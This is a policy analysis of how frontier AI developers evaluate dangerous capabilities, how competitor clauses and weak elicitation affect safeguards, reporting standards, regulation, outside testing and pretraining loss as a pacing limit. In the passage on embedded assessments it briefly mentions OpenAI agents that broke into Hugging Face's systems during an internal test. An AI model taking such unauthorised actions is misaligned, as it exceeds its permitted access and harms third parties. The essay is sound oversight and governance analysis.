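One could reply to Stein-Perlman that exact scores matter less when developers act as a precaution. Once a company treats a model as High, it must apply the safeguards for that level whether the model scored 55% or 75%, so an elicitation gap of 20 points doesn't change the decision. This is a good defence of the High biology classifications for ChatGPT agent and Astra, so outsiders needn't settle every dispute about those scores.

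The reply fails when weak testing keeps a company from becoming concerned. A developer can say that it "cannot rule out" an ability only after test results give it reason to suspect that ability, so the companies that do the least to elicit abilities will also see the fewest reasons for precaution. If OpenAI had stopped Astra's browser test after ten hours, for example, it would have had less reason for concern.

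A developer that treats a model as having crossed one threshold as a precaution still faces a difficult decision about the next. After treating Astra as High in biology, OpenAI had to decide whether it was Critical, and relied on scores that fell below preliminary marks. Astra fell short on the AAV test, and the better of its two results on a test of how coronaviruses enter cells was 0.45 against a mark of 0.75. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, reported that the model was among the first to design plausible proteins within the test's limits. SecureBio also saw the first answer to receive a full score on a test of evading DNA screening, although its experts doubted that the method was practical. SecureBio's findings don't show that Astra was Critical, but they make its scores below the preliminary marks less reassuring.

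AI research presents the same problem. OpenAI kept Astra below High partly because it solved 32 of 41 real research bugs (78.05%), which was below the indicative score. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so if the indicative score is only slightly higher, better tools or a few more attempts could change the result. In such a case, the developer has taken no precaution that would make up for an underestimate.

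Developers also use scores to decide which models in a family get the safeguards. Anthropic gave stronger safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, partly because of their results in the same tests. If poor elicitation had lowered Sonnet 4's results, the safeguards on Opus 4 would not have protected anyone from Sonnet 4.

Cost makes precaution less likely at higher levels. Suppose p is the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, L is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C is their cost. Acting is worthwhile when

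p × L > C, or p > C/L

If L is 100 and C is 1, a 1% chance is enough to justify the safeguards, and the developer hardly needs an exact score. If C rises to 20 because the safeguards include delaying a major training run, the chance has to be above 20%, and the developer needs tests that can distinguish a 10% risk from a 30% risk. A company that ignores harm to other people will use a smaller L and wait for stronger evidence.

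A company could classify a model correctly, or even too cautiously, and still release it with inadequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards will work.

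## Commitments that depend on what other developers do

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to strengthen the safeguards on its own model. Rivals can also use a threshold to coordinate, each accepting a costly safeguard because the others accept it at the same level of danger. The first use works if the developer tests its models consistently and keeps the elicitation gap smaller than its safety buffer. Coordination also requires each developer to know whether its rivals' models have reached the same level.

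A capability threshold can change what a company does even if outsiders can't interpret the company's test scores. Holden Karnofsky (2026) led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without a policy of this kind. Researchers prioritized filters against such requests largely because of the policy, and teams across the company had to help run them. He is less sure that the policy improved security, because it drew effort towards protecting model weights and perhaps away from many duller improvements. Karnofsky is defending his own work, but the benefit he describes didn't require anyone to compare Anthropic's scores with a rival's.

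### The argument from incomparable settings

The case that different test settings defeat coordination has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer will accept a very costly safeguard, such as a long pause, only if rivals with equally dangerous models accept it too.
2. To know whether they have, it must know which rivals' models are equally dangerous.
3. It must learn this from the results its rivals publish.
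4. Rivals use different settings, so their published results don't show which models are equally dangerous.
5. Developers therefore can't use capability thresholds to coordinate very costly safeguards.

Premise 1 is plausible for long pauses but false for many less demanding measures. Anthropic promises to keep its AI Safety Level 3 protections whatever its competitors do. OpenAI delayed its largest training run in August 2026 because of its own test results and a security incident, not because rivals had agreed to do the same. But that delay lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky thinks protecting model weights from state-backed attackers could require a pause of years. He doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework.

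Karnofsky also doubts that better information would solve the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He thinks AI development doesn't fit this model, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies would keep going even if everyone's test results were perfectly comparable. He doesn't name the companies, so readers can't check the claim.

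Premise 2 fails when a rival declares its own model dangerous. Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, other developers didn't need to compare scores to learn that it had serious cyber abilities. A rival's silence is harder to interpret, because the rival may have a weaker model, a higher threshold or less thorough tests.

Premise 3 is too strong, because developers can test one another's public models. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, the company chooses a "reference class" of comparable models for each new frontier model, including models from other developers. Meta tests them itself, so it can use the same settings throughout, and includes the results in its report. However, Meta usually can't switch off a competitor's safeguards unless the competitor has released the model's weights. It also can't test a model that the competitor uses only internally.

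Whether premise 4 holds depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the elicitation gaps for models A and B both lie between 0 and g points. The real difference in ability can then differ from the measured one by at most g:

|[R(A) − R(B)] − [A's score − B's score]| ≤ g

In AISI's example, a larger token budget might raise a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, so g could easily be 25 points for developers with very different budgets. A 40-point lead would still show that one model was more capable, but a 10-point lead would not. The leading developers' models often have similar scores, as Mythos 5.1 and Astra did on the Virology Capabilities Test.

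Developers could also write the test settings into the threshold. Meta has partly done this for cyberattacks. It concludes that a model's cyber risk is moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts and no guidance. A competitor could apply the same rule to its own model. The two companies might still use different challenges and token limits, since Meta doesn't fix the list of challenges and promises only a "generous" token budget.

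The conclusion therefore holds only when developers' models are close in ability or unreleased. In those cases, developers can't rely on published scores to coordinate, and a pause would matter most to a company's competitive position.

Even comparable scores might not persuade rivals to act. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. A developer that can't show whether a risk is low or high might have good reason to pause but be unable to convince others to do the same.

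### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It removed that language in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

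Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping the existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy required at higher capability levels, is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

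To make up for the weaker promises, Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. In a Risk Report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has also promised to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when competitors' models make the additional risk small.

The old commitment also had an escape clause, whose earlier versions GovAI traces. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

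Poor information about competitors does more damage under Anthropic's rewritten policy than under the old one. The old policy began with strong safeguards for future models and let Anthropic lower them if competitors had weaker ones. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, the old policy would have kept the stronger safeguards in place, while the new one leaves the weaker ones.

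GovAI's first reaction was negative, mainly because it thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In its view, breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and keeping it by pausing would have been a credible warning to others. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but defended deployment would have less effect. GovAI also worried that other companies would weaken their policies without becoming more open in return. It thought Anthropic could have made more promises that were unconditional, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone.

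GovAI became more positive about Anthropic's new policy on closer reading. It considered a real pause unlikely even under the old policy, and thought it better for a company to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it would not honour. It also valued the new reports on internal models and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection. Its main remaining concern about the reports was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

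This favourable view depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused. If the old commitment had even a modest chance of stopping a dangerous release, dropping it made such a release more likely, and better reports might not make up for that. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. But it has not stated a condition that outsiders could use to check its decision.

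### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let competitors' behaviour affect their safeguards. Meta has no clause that lowers its requirements because of a rival, but it compares its models with those already available.

| Clause | Effect | What the developer must know | Do published results supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | No, because this requires a forecast about unreleased models |
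| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if needed | Every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | Rarely, and one secretive competitor is enough to prevent it |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | Make a significant effort to match a better safeguard, not necessarily with a delay | The safeguard works better and costs no more than it cost the competitor | Partly; its cost is often missing |
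| OpenAI: marginal risk | May lower its own requirements in that area | A rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Partly; OpenAI can also test the public model |
| Google DeepMind: deployment | May judge the added risk acceptable | What other public models can do and how well their safeguards work | Partly |
| Google DeepMind: security | May accept security that matches other developers' | How well others protect similar models | Only in general terms |
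| Meta: comparison models | Informs its risk assessment | What comparable models can do | Meta can test public models itself |

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. That is hard to judge even from inside the company, and would be harder for a rival's model. The clause about strong safety measures also requires evidence about all the relevant competitors. If there were five, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have good enough evidence about all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

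Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the situation that motivated the rewrite, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others already pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These steps make the decision more visible but don't require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause about competitors applies.

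OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

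The missing safeguards make this easier to check, because a model that rarely refuses is simpler to test than a well-guarded one. If the rival has released the weights, OpenAI can also fine-tune the model. OpenAI would still have to test the model against its own definition of High or Critical, because the rival may use a different threshold. OpenAI also can't see everything the rival does to detect misuse. If the rival quickly closes suspicious accounts, its model might be safer than its answers to dangerous questions suggest.

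When OpenAI decides whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, using public evidence about their safeguards. The marginal-risk clause's conditions don't apply to this step, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a release decision without any public announcement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, has no clause for lowering safeguards because of a rival. But OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause in that framework is still relevant.

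Google DeepMind has more freedom because it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when judging whether a release adds acceptable risk. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches the protection of models with similar capabilities or risks. It doesn't promise to announce when it relies on these comparisons, or to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind argues that some measures do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. For example, strong security around one model is of limited use if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere.

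Published descriptions of security are too general to compare closely. OpenAI lists encryption, access controls, monitoring and outside audits, but doesn't place its protection on the scale Google DeepMind uses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the security principles in the 2025 version because readers can't tell from them how secure the company is.

Small errors in judging competitors' safeguards can compound. If two developers each have safeguards with a strength of 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10%, then lowering their own to the level they perceive takes both to 90, and to 81 at the next review. If each stayed 5% above the perceived level, the first drop would be to 94.5, and the decline would be slower but would continue. Publicly acknowledging that they had lowered their safeguards would help more, because the competitor could point out the mistake.

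Under Meta's framework, the measured effect of a new model can depend on which AI models already exist. Meta may run uplift studies, which compare people who have its model with a control group that has only existing resources, including existing AI models. If 10% of people complete a task without AI, 40% with a competitor's model and 50% with Meta's, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but it would be 40 if the control group had no AI. The smaller figure describes what Meta's release would add, but several companies could each report a small uplift while the total risk from their models kept growing.

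Meta also changed its responses, replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level. However, it made the policy stricter in one respect, because both levels are now easier to reach. A model needs only to "substantially contribute" to a threat, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one.

### The incentive to test weakly

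A developer that pays for its own safeguards has a financial reason to test weakly. Suppose the safeguards for a threshold cost 10 units, and strong testing has an 80% chance of triggering them, while weak testing has a 30% chance. The developer's expected safeguard cost is then 8 units with strong testing and 3 units with weak testing.

| Testing | Chance of triggering safeguards | Expected cost |
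|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 8 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 3 |

Weak testing saves 5 units on average, plus the cost of the extra testing. Testing can be weak without anyone falsifying a result. Staff might keep improving the scaffold when a model does badly on a product benchmark, but stop improving it for a dangerous-capability evaluation once the score is safely below the threshold.

The incentive grows with the cost of the safeguards. If C is that cost, the expected saving from weak testing is

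(0.8 − 0.3) × C

A pause that cost 100 units would raise the saving to 50. Karnofsky describes this kind of pressure at Anthropic. Under the old policy, crossing one of the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research could have forced the company to slow down or pause, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is first-hand evidence of this pressure, although he was also arguing for the policy change that would relieve it.

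A milder response can therefore protect people better if developers apply it more honestly. Suppose a pause would prevent 100 units of harm, but a company that has crossed the threshold admits it only 10% of the time. The expected benefit is 10 units. A milder safeguard that prevents 30 units, and that the company applies 70% of the time, has an expected benefit of 21. But if the company would honour the pause commitment 40% of the time, the pause would have an expected benefit of 40 and be the better policy. The case for Anthropic's change depends partly on how strongly costs distort its judgement, which outsiders can't measure.

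Competitor clauses give a developer an incentive to make its rivals look worse. GovAI notes that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and used the escape clause, it would have had reason to argue that its models added little risk. A developer could support such an argument by testing a rival's model thoroughly and its own lightly. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss erred in the opposite direction, so readers need the test settings for both models to tell which one a comparison favors.

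### Counterweights

Fear of liability could offset part of what a developer saves by testing weakly. If a model contributed to a disaster, its developer might have to explain in court why it had ignored a standard testing method. In the earlier example, a developer would lose money on average by testing weakly if the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty exceeded 5 units. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 50 units, or five times the cost of the safeguards.

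Karnofsky thinks companies will try to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own public goals, and that outsiders can pressure them by comparing their reports. That pressure depends on how much the public cares about AI risk. It is also less effective when reports omit test settings, because a company that tests thoroughly can then look worse than one that tests less.

Employees are in a better position to notice weak testing. Anthropic shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Its staff can report possible violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These protections are most useful when staff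 can see both the score and how the testers reached it.

Outside testers can catch what the company misses or prefers not to find, but the frameworks require them only in limited circumstances. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its main procedures, but this doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it decides a model needs deeper testing, if suitable evaluators are available.

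Anthropic took precautions with Opus 4 before it had proof of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent and Astra. These cases are the strongest evidence that financial incentives alone don't explain developers' decisions. But Anthropic could still release Opus 4, and OpenAI's delays over Astra lasted only weeks, so neither decision shows whether a company would accept a long pause.

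## Common reporting rules, outside testing and shared measures

Developers could report their test settings in a common form, let one outside group test all of their models, or agree on a measure that depends little on those settings. A common form improves disclosure, but a developer can fill it in and still test weakly. An outside group can test rival developers' models in the same way, but it usually knows less about each model than its developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic began publicly debating a shared measure in November 2026.

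### Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of test results that shows which settings were not reported for each result. In June 2026 the database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards by Dhar and colleagues.

The database identifies every result by up to five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the composite index if there is one, the benchmark itself, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, in results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Identifying results this way would distinguish the two AAV tests that Anthropic and OpenAI reported under the same name.

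The database also checks whether each result includes the minimum information a stranger would need to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this is only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For an agent, it also includes the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the run limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits, even though a token limit alone can decide whether an agent crosses a threshold.

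Developers reported 0.0% of the basic settings on average, and outsiders reported 16.6%, across 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had published results. The true gap could be smaller, because the records come from standard testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, and may omit a setting such as temperature if the developer gave it only in the text of a long system card.

Readers can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% limit. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since the limit doesn't account for sampling error. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by that much.

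Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks and 15.1% of those on agent benchmarks. The first figure is encouraging for public safety tests, but many dangerous-capability evaluations are agent tasks. Outsiders also can't report results on a private test such as Anthropic's CoBench.

Reuel and colleagues don't assign grades or set a pass mark. They also let evaluators leave fields blank, because earlier schemes that relied on long forms had little uptake. Their scheme only improves disclosure. A developer could fill in every required field after testing with a poor scaffold, and two developers with complete records could still have used different scaffolds. Few fields are required, and for an ordinary benchmark they don't include the prompt.

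*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people and arrangements behind a test. Its template covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also covers the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind the test. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some written by developers and some by outside testers. Each report got 0 for an item it omitted, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one.

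The average score over all items was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the test's limitations (1.30), scope (1.25) and procedures (1.15), and much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on how testers were chosen and paid (0.15). A reader who doesn't know that a tester had only a week, or a version of the model that refused questions, may attribute a low test score to the model's lack of ability. Outside testers did not consistently report these details better than developers did. METR's report on one Claude model scored 0 for access, while OpenAI's system card for o1 scored 1.

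These scores measure what a report mentions, not how good the testing was. A report that says it had no review and justifies this can get full marks for review. A reader can use an audit card to decide how far to trust a low score, but somebody still has to run a better test. STREAM asks for more detail than either format on chemical and biological tests, and is also voluntary. Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 governance frameworks, including laws, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation.

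### European and Californian rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so developers have a strong reason to follow the Code.

Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods. Their testing has to match the skill of the attackers in the relevant threat scenario, and the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model. In the notation used earlier, the Code's target is R(M), the highest score a realistic attacker could reach. The Code leaves the settings c to the developer and gives no value for any setting it tells testers to adjust.

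The Code therefore addresses under-measurement directly but does very little to make results comparable across developers. Two developers could comply in good faith with different token limits because they had different attackers in mind or different views of the state of the art. Developers send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most, so officials may be able to compare test settings that rivals and outside researchers never see.

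California's Senate Bill 53 works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. Besides the risk-assessment summaries and results already mentioned, large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model. A summary can satisfy the law without mentioning the number of attempts or the token budget. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might apply to a developer that concealed an obviously inadequate test, but a court could hardly use it to decide whether a budget of 10 million tokens was enough.

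According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The law is also meant to generate evidence for later policy. California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks must be, and its choice may influence other states, since the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. If the state asked for the attempts, budget, scaffold and model version behind each score, it would close most of the gaps in the September 2026 system cards with very little burden on developers.

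OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework to both sets of rules. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, along with model reporting, incident response and advice from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for harmful manipulation, so the new rules seem to have widened the list of risks that OpenAI writes about. But they still let OpenAI choose the number of attempts and the token budget for its tests, as the Preparedness Framework does.

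Lawmakers have a good reason not to write a fixed token budget into a statute. AISI's tests with 2.5 million tokens and with 50 million produced very different results for the same models, and a law that had set the smaller figure would now let developers comply with weak tests. A rule for when to stop testing would stay useful for longer. A regulator could require developers to keep raising the budget until a tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point to the score, which is how AISI decided whether a score had levelled off. In AISI's example, described earlier, a tenfold increase adds about 18 points, so a developer couldn't stop at 10 million tokens. Some scores might keep rising for very long, so the rule would also need a ceiling, such as the most that a realistic attacker could spend.

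### One tester for several developers

If one outside group runs all the models itself, readers don't need to correct for differences in developers' settings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to the group's reports on models from several companies and notes how each report came about. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) in partnership with their developers. It tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025 without company involvement. AISI runs models from several developers with the same simple scaffold and token cap. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has run DeepSeek's models and American models on the same benchmarks.

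FAR.AI's chemistry questions, described earlier, show how a common set-up makes models easier to compare. OpenAI's two models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by at least 15 points, and Claude led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 10. With about 400 questions, chance rarely produces a gap of more than about 7 points, so both gaps probably reflect real differences in what the models knew. If each company had run the questions itself, a reader would first have had to check whether differences in prompts or refusals explained the gaps.

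Testing models with a common set-up can still be unfair, as HAL's misleading ranking of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench showed. But a group that looks for the best scaffold for each model no longer tests them all under identical conditions.

OpenAI accepts in its guidance on outside testing that the scaffold can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. It thinks, sensibly, that the most useful reports specify what claim the set-up was designed to test. A tester who wants to claim that one model is more capable than another can use a uniform set-up that takes little effort. One who wants to claim that no realistic attacker could succeed has to push each model as hard as possible, and the resulting scores may be useless for ranking.

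#### Access, time and control

Outside testers mostly work through an external interface shortly before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR had about two weeks each with Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That may be enough for a standard set of tasks, but METR's elicitation work alone took two to three engineer-weeks for some earlier models. A group that has to test several companies' new releases in the same month will have even less time for each. If it spends the same small effort on every model, the results will be comparable but may all underestimate the models' capabilities.

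*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that developers largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. According to a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind paid its external evaluators, collected their data and analyses, and had its own experts rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but didn't name the testers. It also said that it gave outsiders a helpful-only or base version of its model without filters, and that it released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests.

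Developers' control over publication can distort the record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose half of all outside tests reflect well on the developer. If developers allow testers to publish 90% of the favourable reports and 50% of the unfavourable ones, 64% of the published reports will be favourable. To correct for this, a reader would need to know how many tests went unpublished. METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen avoids this problem because anyone can download the weights and no company has to approve publication. Testers can't do the same with the most capable closed models until those models are on sale.

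*Embedded Assessments* proposes to address the access problem by placing independent evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. The proposal also draws on an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Testing a finished product through an interface would not have covered that incident.

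Evaluators working inside a company can ask staff which scaffold works best, read failed runs and see unreleased models. They are much more likely to notice weak elicitation than an outsider who has only an interface and two weeks to test. Comparing companies is harder because each would probably insist on confidentiality. An evaluator who had worked inside two rivals would know both companies' settings, but the comparison might never reach the public or the other company.

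### What companies do with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether anything happens after an outside test. It covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation groups from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. It classed 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

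Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 of these, but not to the other 154 (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly credited the finding.

This definition is strict and will miss some real responses. A company that quietly fixes a jailbreak has little reason to announce the fix, and a full description could help attackers. But even if companies had silently dealt with half of the 154, about 43% of the significant findings would still have gone without a proportionate response. Outsiders also can't verify a silent fix, so it doesn't help them judge how far to trust the company next time.

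Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center's researchers contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have established ways to hold organisations to account. They recommend formal rules on access, response, remedies, verification and follow-up. A modest start would be to require developers to reply publicly to findings within a fixed time. A developer could still reject a finding, but if it blamed a poor set-up, it would have to say what was wrong.

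### A common limit on pretraining loss

Outside testers still have to coax a good performance out of each model. Pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put forward on 22 November 2026, needs almost no coaxing. In pretraining, the first and longest-established stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

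loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss.

A tester can calculate perplexity without choosing a scaffold, a number of attempts or a rule for refusals, by running the raw model over a fixed text and recording the probabilities it assigns. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. These limits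 have the same form as capability thresholds, but use perplexity in place of a test score.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, although he accepted that they would help competitors see where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, describes the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The sample of text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports Ord's suspicion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

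#### Why the scales don't match

Each developer measures loss on its own text, which has to be private because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. But some text is much easier to predict than other text. Repetitive code, for example, gives a lower loss than dense, unusual code, so two companies could get different figures from equally good models.

Developers also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms of their token probabilities add up to −900 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13. A tester can remove this difference by dividing by the number of characters instead, but the difference in text would remain.

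For these reasons, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan thinks two companies' curves can be compared by shape but not by height, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A ratio such as OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration stays the same when the units change. It would also be informative if another company's curve bent at the same time. But the curves don't show which company is ahead, and a limit of 0.85 would mean something different at each company.

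Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this is fairly easy to solve. An independent body could compile one test text for all the leading companies. It would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data and run the test inside each company, since no developer is likely to hand over the weights of an unreleased model. This would be much less work than agreeing on scaffolds for dozens of agent tasks.

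Pachocki himself lists some harder problems. Loss has no direct link to any particular danger, so a developer whose model reaches 0.85 still doesn't know whether it can help make a weapon. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's list also includes uncertainty about how low loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. Neither problem troubles Larsen and colleagues, who want developers to slow down now and so don't need to find the exact level at which danger begins. The problems matter more to someone who wants a limit to apply only once models become dangerous.

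### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed Pachocki's contribution and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write code and solve scientific problems, and much recent progress has come from this training. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, gives the figures Kaplan used. The right-hand column is Anthropic's own capabilities index.

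| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved enormously.

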